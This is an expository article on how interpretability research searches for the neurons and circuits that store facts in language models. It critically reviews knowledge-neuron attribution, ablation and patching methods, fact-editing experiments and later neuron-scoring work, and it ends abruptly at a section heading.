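# Neurons and circuits as units of stored knowledge in language models: how they are searched for and what the searches recover

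## What a neuron, a circuit and a stored fact are

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and a large one will complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" even though the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The model produces "Dublin" using its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. What a model can state from its weights alone is called parametric knowledge. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, have spent several years looking for the parts of a model that produce particular facts. Some searches return a handful of single neurons, and others return a circuit, a small subgraph of the network that leads from the prompt to the answer. Judging between these results requires knowing what counts as a fact, what the parts are, and how much the standard experiments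 on those parts can show.

### Facts and fill-in-the-blank prompts

Most of this research writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used such triples to test language models. They wrote a template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", filled in the subject, left the object blank and checked how highly the model ranked the right word. They count a model as knowing the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can complete "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence".

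The definition has lasted because it is easy to apply. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) still gives "answers the corresponding question correctly" as the most common meaning of knowing for a language model. But the definition can count a model as knowing a fact it doesn't know, and it can also miss knowledge. Petroni and colleagues claimed only a lower bound on what a model knows, because some templates work better than others. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports more extreme cases, in which a model failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts and yet ranked it above every wrong candidate.

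It can also count a guess as knowledge. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reviews evidence that BERT, an early Google model that fills in masked words, can arrive at answers from shallow cues in the wording. A model that completes one sentence correctly may also fail on a paraphrase of it. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) asks whether a model can really know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. The search for a fact's location starts from prompts of this kind, so it finds the parts of the model that produce an answer to certain wordings, and some of those parts may be producing guesses.

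### Inside a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers; in BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, the list has 768 entries. From then on each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any point it is simply the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the stream at token $i$ after layer $l$ is

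$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a_i^l$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $f_i^l$ that of its feed-forward block, or MLP. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, which yields a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give the other tokens within its view, takes a weighted sum of what it reads from their streams and adds the result to the current token's stream. In "The capital of Ireland is", the model predicts the next word at "is", so information about Ireland has to get there from an earlier position. Only attention heads can move it, because an MLP works on one position at a time.

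### The MLP as a key-value memory

MLPs hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, which makes them an obvious place to look for facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the block, without its bias terms, as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Here $x$ is the vector that the block reads from the residual stream, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Row $k_i$ of the matrix $K$ and row $v_i$ of the matrix $V$ belong to the same inner unit, called a neuron in this literature. The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the input points the same way as the neuron's input vector $k_i$. The neuron adds its output vector $v_i$, scaled by its activation $m_i$, to the stream. BERT-base has 3,072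 neurons in each of its 12 blocks, or 36,864 in total.

The formula almost matches that of a "neural memory", an older design that compares a query with a list of keys and returns a weighted mix of the values attached to them. The input vector is therefore called a key, which detects a pattern, and the output vector is called a value, which holds what should follow.

An invented example shows how the sum behaves. The stream has three entries, which are also the scores of the candidate answers Dublin, London and Cork. At the end of "The capital of Ireland is", the block receives $x = (1, 1, 1)$, so the three answers are tied.

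- Neuron 1 responds to questions about capitals. Its key is $(1, 1, 0)$ and its value is $(2, 3, 0)$, so it favours London and, less strongly, Dublin.
- Neuron 2 responds to Ireland. Its key is $(0, 1, 1)$ and its value is $(2, 0, 3)$, so it favours Cork and, less strongly, Dublin.
- Neuron 3 has the key $(-1, 0, 0)$. Its dot product is $-1$, which $f$ turns into zero, and it writes nothing.

The other two neurons both reach an activation of 2, and the block outputs

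$$2 \cdot (2, 3, 0) + 2 \cdot (2, 0, 3) = (8, 6, 6).$$

Adding this to the stream gives $(9, 7, 7)$. Dublin then has a probability of 79% among the three, although it doesn't have the highest score in either neuron's output.

Real blocks usually behave like this. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of them. For at least about 68% of inputs, the top-scoring token in a layer's output was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron in that layer. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a stop word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases.

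The evidence that keys detect patterns is good. The researchers drew 160 keys at random, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, mostly shared endings in the lower layers and shared topics, such as television shows, in the upper ones. The evidence about values is weaker. In layers 1 to 10, the token that a neuron's value ranked highest almost never matched the word that followed the passage that most activated its key. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still means that the great majority of neurons didn't match. None of the example patterns the researchers print is a fact about a particular subject. The formula is exact, but describing it as a memory is an interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories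 Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of the same sum.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

A circuit is a claim about how several units, such as neurons, work together. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat the whole model as a graph whose nodes are the terms of the computation, such as neurons, attention heads and token vectors, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. For instance, an edge runs from an attention head to a later MLP because the MLP reads a stream to which the head has added its output. Since the stream is a sum, an experimenter can alter the head's contribution without changing the rest of the MLP's input. A circuit for the Ireland prompt might consist of the token "Ireland", an MLP that enriches it,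 a head that carries the result to "is" and another MLP that raises "Dublin".

Circuit studies differ in what they count as a node. Rai and colleagues note that the first studies used features, which are human-interpretable properties of the input, and that later ones mostly use components of the transformer. Such a component can be one neuron or an entire MLP, so a circuit with few nodes can still contain many neurons. For example, a circuit that includes ten whole MLPs of BERT-base contains over 30,000 neurons.

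Wang and colleagues also turned the definition into an experiment, in which they disable every node outside the proposed circuit and check whether the circuit still does the task. Their circuit consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Because the answer appears in the prompt, this task doesn't require the model to recall a fact from its weights.

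### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers disable a node by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with another value and measuring what the model loses. The result depends on the replacement value. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues found it noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a unit's usual level of activity as a constant. They preferred the mean, the unit's average activation over a reference set of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the mean can fail too, because if a unit's activations lie on a circle, their average lies at the centre, where no real activation falls. Resampling avoids this by taking the activation from a run on a different prompt, but each prompt then needs a suitable partner.

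We can apply all three replacements to the invented block. Suppose that neuron 1 averages 1.5 and neuron 2 averages 0.5 over a mixed set of questions, and that on "The capital of England is" neuron 1 again reaches 2 while neuron 2 stays at 0. The table shows the block's answer to the Ireland prompt after each replacement, and the probability of Dublin.

| Replacement value | Neuron 1 (capitals) | Neuron 2 (Ireland) |
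|---|---|---|
| None | Dublin, 79% | Dublin, 79% |
| Zero | Cork, 12% | London, 12% |
| Mean | Dublin, 69% | London, 27% |
| From the England prompt | Dublin, 79% | London, 12% |

Neuron 2 matters on every test. Neuron 1 looks indispensable under zero ablation, mildly helpful under mean ablation and irrelevant under resampling. Resampling misses neuron 1 because both prompts ask for a capital, so the neuron does the same thing in both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that, in general, such a test finds only the parts of the model that handle the difference between the two prompts. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version of the same sentence finds the parts that deal with language.

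Activation patching is the broader technique of copying activations from one run into another. The experimenter runs a source prompt and saves its activations, then runs a second prompt with one saved activation replacing the model's own, records how the output changes, and repeats this for every component of interest. Copying from the altered prompt into the original is the resampling test from the table, and it shows whether a component is necessary. Copying from the original into the altered prompt shows whether the component is sufficient. In the invented block, inserting neuron 2's activation from the Ireland run into a run of "The capital of England is" changes the answer from London to Dublin, so neuron 2 is sufficient to restore the Irish answer in that setting.

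Restoring components and corrupting them can give different results. If an answer requires two components at once, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but corrupting only one breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, and corrupting only one leaves it unchanged. Because a component may hold half of what the answer requires, an unchanged answer does not establish that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, contrary to the rule given in *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these techniques for non-experts.

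Researchers use terms such as "ablation" loosely, so two papers that both report "ablating" a unit may describe quite different experiments. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as one kind of ablation and lists six choices that define a test, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether the experimenter ablates the circuit or everything outside it.

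### Influence, necessity and storage

Three claims about a unit are often confused. The weakest is that the unit influences the answer, so that changing it changes the probability of "Dublin". Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) showed influence in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* by setting the activations of "knowledge neurons" to zero. These are units that their attribution method credits with a large share of a correct answer's probability. The probability of the correct answer fell by 29.03% on average. A fall of that size need not change which answer is most likely, just as setting neuron 1 to its mean lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 79% to 69% but leaves it the most likely answer.

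A unit is necessary if the answer fails without it. Whether a unit is necessary depends on the prompt, the value that replaces the unit's activation and the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that start copying the name only when the usual heads are disabled, so a unit that the model normally uses can seem unnecessary when an experimenter removes it.

Saying that a unit stores a fact is a stronger claim still, because it means that the link from Ireland to Dublin lies in the unit's own weights. Showing that the unit is necessary does not establish this. Ablating the attention head that carries "Ireland" to the end of the prompt may well remove the answer, but that head need not hold anything about Dublin, and it may carry "France" or "Peru" in the same way. In the invented block, both neurons are necessary under zero ablation, but neither stores the fact. One favours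 capitals, the other favours Irish cities, and only their sum favours Dublin over both other capitals and other Irish cities. Evidence of storage would have to show at least that the unit responds to this subject and relation under many wordings, and that its output favours this object in particular.

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same neuron search on grammar and found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities the model gave to such words but had only a limited effect on which word was most probable. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. That conclusion may be too broad, but the results support a narrower one, that a neuron can pass both this search and this suppression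 test without holding any fact about the world.

These experiments have led to three views of where facts are stored. The first is that a few neurons express a fact. The second is that a circuit of attention heads and MLPs recalls it. The third is that it is spread over many redundant routes. The views differ on whether the units found hold facts at all, whether repeating the search finds the same units, and whether finding them shows where to edit the model.

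## The view that a few neurons express a fact

The best-known case for this view comes from Dai and colleagues, who introduced the term "knowledge neuron". Building on the description of the MLP as a key-value memory, they proposed that a fact is stored in a few of its slots, whose neurons express the fact by becoming active. On this view, given "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___", a few neurons would activate at the blank, and their output vectors would make the model more likely to predict "Baku". Attention heads would only move information between tokens.

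To test this, the researchers scored each neuron in BERT-base by its contribution to the probability of the correct answer. They kept the handful that scored well under many wordings of the same fact, then altered those neurons to see how this affected the model's output.

### The attribution score

The simplest way to score a neuron is to take the gradient, which measures how fast the probability of the correct answer would change if the neuron's activation moved slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that the gradient can miss an input's effect, using the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The paper's remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the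 gradient along the path from a baseline value to the actual one.

Dai and colleagues apply this to single neurons, with zero as the baseline. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter fixes a neuron's activation at $w$, and let $\bar{w}$ be the activation that the model computes by itself. A small step $dw$ changes the probability by about $P'(w)\,dw$. Adding up these changes from 0 to $\bar{w}$, and writing each point on the way as $\alpha \bar{w}$, gives the score:

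$$\mathrm{Attr} = \int_0^{\bar{w}} P'(w)\,dw = \bar{w} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w})\,d\alpha.$$

A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point, so the researchers take 20 evenly spaced ones:

$$\mathrm{Attr} \approx \frac{\bar{w}}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,\bar{w}\right).$$

In an invented example with four points instead of 20, a neuron has an activation of 2.0, and the gradients at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.05. Their average is 0.05, so the score is $2.0 \times 0.05 = 0.10$, and the neuron accounts for about 10 percentage points of the correct answer's probability. If the curve had flattened by the end and the last gradient were zero, the score would be 0.075, but a score based only on the last gradient would be zero.

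By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability lost when an experimenter sets this one neuron to zero and runs the rest of the model as usual. Sundararajan and colleagues prove more generally that the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, a property they call completeness. If only one input changes, its score equals the whole difference. So Dai and colleagues' score estimates the effect of a zero ablation, which running the model twice would measure exactly. In a 2021 forum discussion of Dai and colleagues, a commenter named Paul similarly doubted that the attribution method mattered much, and suggested that it may just be a slightly noisy way of searching for neurons whose removal does damage.

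Gradients can still save time. Ablating the neurons of BERT-base one by one takes 36,864 runs per prompt. One backward pass gives the gradients of many neurons at once, so an experimenter who scales all the neurons of a layer together from zero to their actual values needs 20 passes per layer, or 240 for the whole model. The scores within a layer then add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer, but a neuron's own score may not match the effect of zeroing that neuron alone.

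Even with such savings, *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* notes that the computation integrated gradients require restricts their use on large models, which have millions of neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, recommends gradient methods as a first step when there are many candidates, but warns that gradients are only a local proxy and do not show that a unit is necessary.

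### The refining step

A high score on one prompt doesn't tie a neuron to a fact. The neuron might raise "Baku" because the grammar of that sentence calls for a noun. Dai and colleagues call such neurons false positives and try to remove them as follows:

1. Take several prompts that express the same fact in different words.
2. Score every neuron at the blank for each prompt.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score.
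4. Keep only the neurons that pass in about 70% of the prompts.

If the highest neuron score on a prompt is 0.30, the cut-off is 0.06, so the neuron from the example above passes with 0.10. With ten prompts, it would have to pass on about seven.

The researchers expect this to work because the prompts differ in syntax and vocabulary but all express the same fact. A neuron that expresses the fact should therefore score well on nearly all of them, while a neuron that responds to a particular sentence structure should score well only on the prompts with that structure. The prompts come from PARAREL, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set to test whether models answer paraphrases consistently. The templates for the relation between a product and its manufacturer include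 "[X] is produced by [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]".

This argument works well against neurons that track syntax but is weaker against other false positives. All the prompts about the capital of Azerbaijan share the word "Azerbaijan", the idea of a capital and the answer "Baku". A neuron that raises "Baku" in any context will therefore survive the filter, as will one that responds to any question about a capital. An obvious control would be to run the same templates on a different country and discard the neurons that still score well. The to-do list for *knowledge neurons*, an open-source replication of the method, includes a similar check, using negative examples that express a different fact in the same way. The choice of what to vary also determines what a search can find. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), for instance, keeps the entity fixed and varies the attribute, so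 it finds neurons for entities.

The filter also assumes that the model uses the same fact under every wording, which is doubtful for BERT. Even when Elazar and colleagues restricted BERT-base to the possible answers for each relation, it gave the same answer to two paraphrases only 58.5% of the time. It answered correctly for 45.8% of facts with the standard template, and for 27.0% it answered correctly with every template. The attribution score requires only that the model give the correct answer some probability, so the search can return "knowledge neurons" for a fact the model gets wrong. Other researchers have since tested how much the neurons themselves depend on the wording.

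The settings also partly determine how many neurons the search returns. Dai and colleagues started with a sharing threshold of 70% and then raised or lowered it until between 2 and 5 neurons remained on average. The cut-off in step 3 is relative to the top score, so a prompt on which no neuron matters much still yields at least one candidate. An earlier version of the paper used a cut-off of 0.3 and a sharing threshold of 50%, and reported 5.99 neurons per fact. Evidence that BERT keeps each fact in a few neurons therefore has to come from how much effect those neurons have, not from how few the search returns.

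### Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

The main experiment used BERT-base-cased, the version of BERT-base that distinguishes capital letters, and covered 27,738 facts from the 34 relations with at least four templates. The search returned an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

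Dai and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that the neurons are specific to their facts. But 1.23 out of 4.13 is about 30%, so a sizeable share of the neurons found for one capital city is also found for another, and those shared neurons can't be what distinguishes Baku from Dublin. The low overlap between relations is less informative than it looks, because different relations often call for different kinds of answer, such as a city, a language or a company. The overlap would therefore also be low if the neurons only favoured a kind of word. An example in the paper's earlier version suggests that such neurons exist. Neuron 1122 of layer 10 appears both for (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku) and for (Kurt Schwertsik, place of birth, Vienna), which have little in common except that both answers are capital cities.

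The researchers then set the activations of each fact's neurons to zero, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03%. Doubling the activations raised it by 31.17%. These changes are relative, so a 29.03% fall would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. For comparison, they ranked neurons by activation alone and applied the same refining step. Suppressing these baseline neurons lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

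About four neurons are roughly 0.01% of the total, and a 29% drop from removing so few is a real effect. The baseline also rules out the idea that removing any four highly active neurons would have the same effect. But the suppression test is less independent than it seems, because the researchers chose the neurons using a score that already estimates how much probability is lost when a neuron is set to zero. The test does add evidence that the effect persists when several neurons are zeroed together, and that it is large on average. The doubling test goes beyond the range over which the score was computed, but Paul thought that it slightly weakened the case. He argued that amplifying a neuron that merely happens to have a large gradient would also raise the answer's probability, whereas amplification shouldn't help so much if the model is really retrieving a stored fact.

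He also pointed out that, in the version he read, suppression lowered the correct answer's probability by only 37.03%, so the neurons evidently don't contain everything the model knows about the fact. The original post's author replied that finding the first 40% or so of where a fact is stored would still be progress, without claiming that Dai and colleagues had done it. The reply is fair, but it replaces the claim that these neurons express the fact with the weaker claim that they contribute a good share of the answer, which a more distributed account could accept.

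In the earlier version, suppressing the neurons also lowered the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated fact by 0.39%, and doubling them lowered it by 0.15%, which the researchers describe as almost no change. Paul thought that 0.39% was more than one would expect from removing six random neurons, since BERT's training regularly switches off a tenth of them. The replication, run on a version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters, obtained similar results overall, with slightly larger effects on unrelated facts. Its developers suspect that their "unrelated" prompts sometimes expressed the same fact. In a later test, however, *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that zeroing the 20 top-scoring neurons in one layer raised the probability of the answer rather than lowering it.

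### Activation on ordinary text

The interventions used the same PARAREL templates as the search, so Dai and colleagues also tested whether the neurons respond to a fact in text not written for the experiment. They crawled sentences through Bing. For each fact, the earlier version of the paper describes ten sentences that mention both the subject and the object, with the object masked; ten that mention only the subject, with a random word masked; and ten chosen at random from the collection.

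The average activation of a fact's neurons was 0.451 on sentences with both subject and object, 0.020 on sentences with the subject only and −0.018 on random sentences. The activation of the baseline neurons did not distinguish between the groups. This comparison is better evidence than the suppression test because it uses new sentences and doesn't repeat the selection criterion. But the groups also differ in the missing word, which is always the object in the first group and can be anything in the other two. A neuron that becomes active wherever a place name is expected would produce the same pattern, even if it had no connection to Azerbaijan.

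The individual sentences partly answer this worry. The researchers sorted the sentences that contain both Azerbaijan and Baku by how strongly they activated the neurons:

| Sentence, with "Baku" masked | Average activation |
|---|---|
| "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan" | 9.40 |
| "Azerbaijan's capital Baku is the architectural love" | 7.95 |
| "Villa, Baku, Azerbaijan." | 0.64 |
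| "Time for sunrise in Baku – Azerbaijan." | 0.54 |

A city name is missing from every sentence, but the neurons respond strongly only to the two that state the capital relation, so they don't merely detect missing place names. They could still detect statements about capitals in general, which the table can't rule out because all its sentences are about Azerbaijan. Sentences about the capital of France would test this. Paul found the result unsurprising because neurons selected on prompts that combine Azerbaijan, Baku and "capital" should be expected to activate less when one of the three is removed, whatever the neurons are for.

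### Updating a fact

If a few neurons hold a fact, changing their output vectors should change the fact. Dai and colleagues tried this in two case studies, which they present as a proof of concept rather than a finished editing method.

The aim of the first was to replace one object with another, for instance to make the model give a different city as a country's capital. The researchers found the knowledge neurons of the original fact and kept only those that fewer than 10% of the other facts in the relation shared, to limit the side effects. For each remaining neuron they changed the output vector $v_i$ to

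$$v_i - \lambda_1 t + \lambda_2 t', \qquad \lambda_1 = 1,\ \lambda_2 = 8,$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the word embeddings of the old and the new object, the vectors with which BERT represents these words. The final layer scores each word by comparing the stream with a vector for that word, so adding a multiple of $t'$ to the output of an active neuron pushes the model towards the new object. The edit involves no further training.

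For each relation, they sampled ten facts that the model had already learned. They chose a random new object of the same type for each fact and edited about four neurons. As a control, they made the same change to an equal number of random neurons.

| Measure | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer changed | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| New object became the top answer | 34.4% | 0.0% |
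| Rise in perplexity, same relation | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Rise in perplexity, other relations | 7.2 | 4.3 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rise means that the edit did harm. The success rate is remarkable for an edit of four vectors, but about two edits in three failed. In roughly 14% of cases, the old answer disappeared but something other than the intended object replaced it. Dai and colleagues conclude that the edit does little harm to other knowledge. It did slightly less harm than editing random neurons within the same relation, but more on other relations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the neurons are specific to one fact.

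The choice of control matters here too. Commenting on an earlier version of the paper, in which he could find only three examples, Paul objected that adding such a difference to the output of any active neuron should push the model, at least crudely, from one word towards the other. The 0.0% for random neurons does not settle the objection, because a random neuron may be inactive on the prompt, and changing the output vector of an inactive neuron has no effect. Editing other neurons that are strongly active on the same prompt would have tested the objection directly.

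### Erasing a relation

In the second case study, the researchers tried to remove a whole relation. For each of four relations that often involve personal information, they found the knowledge neurons of all the facts and kept the 20 that appeared most often. They then set the output vectors of those 20 neurons to zero, so that they no longer wrote anything to the stream.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on it, before and after | Perplexity on other relations, before and after |
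|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1450.0 → 2996.0 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2279.0 → 5202.0 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

In every row, the operation harms the erased relation far more than the others, so the 20 neurons clearly matter more to that relation than to the rest. It is less clear that the operation erases knowledge. A perplexity of 1,450 is about as bad as choosing evenly among 1,450 words, which suggests that BERT knew few of the birthplaces or occupations before anyone removed a neuron. BERT predicted citizenship best, and its perplexity there rose only from 28.0 to 38.3, the smallest increase of the four. Even after the operation, it was much better at citizenship than it had been at the other three relations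 beforehand. The table shows that the model became worse at these relations, but a user who wanted personal information removed would need much more than that.

### The limits that Dai and colleagues name

Dai and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They examined knowledge only through fill-in-the-blank sentences, although a text can convey a fact much less directly, and they leave open whether a model can reason with the facts it stores. They did not study how knowledge neurons interact. This matters for the suppression results, because if either of two neurons were enough to produce the answer, each would receive a low score even though the model needed one of them. Every blank takes a single word, so they did not test answers such as "New York". They also restricted the experiments to factual knowledge, for ease of evaluation, and left models trained on several languages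 to future work.

The developers of the replication adapted the method to GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo, a family of open models that also predict the next word. They moved the measurement from the blank to the end of the prompt and averaged the gradients over the tokens of longer answers. PARAREL doesn't suit these models because many of its templates put the answer in the middle of the sentence. The developers were still looking for a suitable dataset. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) extends the attribution method beyond facts about the world. It finds neurons associated with a model's knowledge of social bias and amplifies them to make the model less biased.

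## Searching for neurons by output effect, by relation and by entity

Dai and colleagues held one fact constant and varied its wording. A search can also hold something else constant, which changes the neurons it finds.

| Held constant | Varied | What the neurons do | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Wording | Raise the probability of the answer | Top layers of BERT-base |
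| One prompt and its answer | Nothing | Raise the log probability of the answer | Layers 17 to 31 of Llama-7B, the upper half |
| One relation | Subject and object | Become active on questions about the relation | Middle layers of Llama-2 |
| One entity | The attribute in question | Become active at the entity's name | Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B |

The searches used different models as well as different methods, so the table doesn't show that every model is arranged in this order. But it does make it unlikely that the searches all found the same "knowledge neurons".

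### Scoring a neuron by what it adds to the answer

*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, by Zeping Yu and Sophia Ananiadou, avoids the cost of gradient attribution by scoring neurons from a single run of the model. Let $h$ be the residual stream as an MLP reads it, and let $mv$ be what one neuron adds, its activation times its output vector. The neuron's score for the answer $w$ is

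$$\mathrm{Imp} = \log p(w \mid h + mv) - \log p(w \mid h).$$

Here $p(w \mid h)$ is the probability the model would give to $w$ if it skipped all the later layers and converted $h$ into a prediction. The score therefore measures the neuron's direct effect on the answer's probability and excludes its effects through later neurons.

The paper illustrates this with a vocabulary of four words whose scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first word is the answer, and its probability starts at 3%. A neuron that adds (3, 1, 1, 1) to the scores raises that probability to 20%, an increase of about 1.8 in log probability. A neuron that adds (6, 4, 4, 4) has the same effect, even though it adds twice as much to the answer's score, because it also adds 3 more to each of the other scores. Doubling the first neuron's activation, so that it adds (6, 2, 2, 2), raises the answer's probability to 64%. A neuron therefore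 can't be judged by its activation or its output vector alone, and the same neuron can matter more or less depending on what is already in the residual stream.

Taking the logarithm changes which neurons the search finds. The researchers divided the path from the initial stream to the final one into 60 equal steps and computed the answer's probability at each. The log probability rose roughly in a straight line over the first 40 steps, while the probability rose mainly over the last 20. Scoring neurons by the rise in probability therefore picks them almost entirely from layers 23 to 31 of Llama-7B, while scoring by the rise in log probability also picks neurons from layer 17 onwards.

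To compare scores, they took trivia questions from TriviaQA whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. This gave 1,350 prompts for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each prompt they set the ten MLP neurons with the highest scores to zero and ran the model again. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer.

| How the ten neurons were chosen | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
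|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Rise in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Rise in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Activation, weighted by the answer's rank in the output vector | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Activation alone | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Removing the most active neurons made the correct answer slightly more likely, presumably because many of them support competing words. The proposed score did best, but only modestly better than the simplest alternatives. All seven alternatives were also computed from a single run of the model, and the paper leaves comparing the score with gradient and causal methods to future work. The starting probabilities were low because of how the prompts were chosen. The correct word only had to be among the model's top ten predictions and ahead of other words of its type, so the model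 would often have given a different answer.

The researchers also split each attention head into neuron-like units. Zeroing the top 200 of these and the top 100 MLP neurons for each prompt lowered the answer's probability by over 99% in both models, compared with 0.14% for random neurons. The paper's totals weaken this as evidence that a few hundred neurons carry the answer. For prompts about languages, the scores of all the MLP neurons in Llama-7B add up to 2.5. The positive scores alone add up to 77.4, of which the top 100 neurons contribute only 6.4. Thousands of small contributions for and against the answer nearly cancel, so removing the top 100 neurons can turn the total against the answer even though they supply less than a tenth of the positive score.

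### Neurons that write the answer and neurons that activate them

A neuron that does nothing for "Dublin" directly may still activate one that does. Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons that write the answer value neurons and those that activate them query neurons. They find the second kind by using the fact that the stream is a sum. If $k$ is the input vector of a value neuron, the dot product that determines its activation splits into one term for each earlier contribution:

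$$k \cdot h = k \cdot h^0 + \sum_j k \cdot (m_j v_j),$$

where $h^0$ is the starting vector and the sum runs over everything that earlier neurons have added. In an invented case, the value neuron has $k = (0, 1, 1)$. An earlier neuron that added (0, 2, 1) contributes 3 to its dot product, while one that added (4, 0, 0) contributes nothing. Only the former helps to activate it, whatever either of them does to the scores of possible answers.

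The main route ran from MLP neurons in the lower and middle layers to attention units in the middle and upper layers, then to MLP neurons near the output. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the lower layers reduced the answer's probability by 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for 1,000 random neurons. A search that scores only direct effects would miss most of these query neurons, although the answer depends on them as heavily as on the neurons it would find.

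Value neurons often promote a type of answer more than a particular one. When the output vector of neuron 3771 in layer 29 of GPT2-large is converted into words, the top ones include Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and Belarus. In Llama-7B, 18 value neurons were in the top 300 for more than half of the prompts about capitals. Only one query neuron was shared that widely, and most query neurons had no recognisable meaning when converted into words.

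Some of the overlap has even less to do with the subject matter. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, applied gradient attribution to multiple-choice questions in Llama-2-7B and found that it also returned neurons for option letters such as "A" and stop words such as "the". They multiplied each neuron's score by

$$\log \frac{\text{number of questions}}{\text{number of questions that returned the neuron} + 1}$$

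and removed the most common neurons altogether. With their 552 questions on school subjects, a neuron returned for five questions has its score multiplied by 4.5, and one returned for 275 has it multiplied by 0.7.

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the neurons found by their version of Dai and colleagues' method, the probabilities of unrelated answers changed as much as those of the target answers. With the corrected search, the probabilities of the target answers changed 5.6 times as much as those of unrelated answers. Testing whether a neuron is specific to one question requires a comparison across questions.

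### Neurons for a relation

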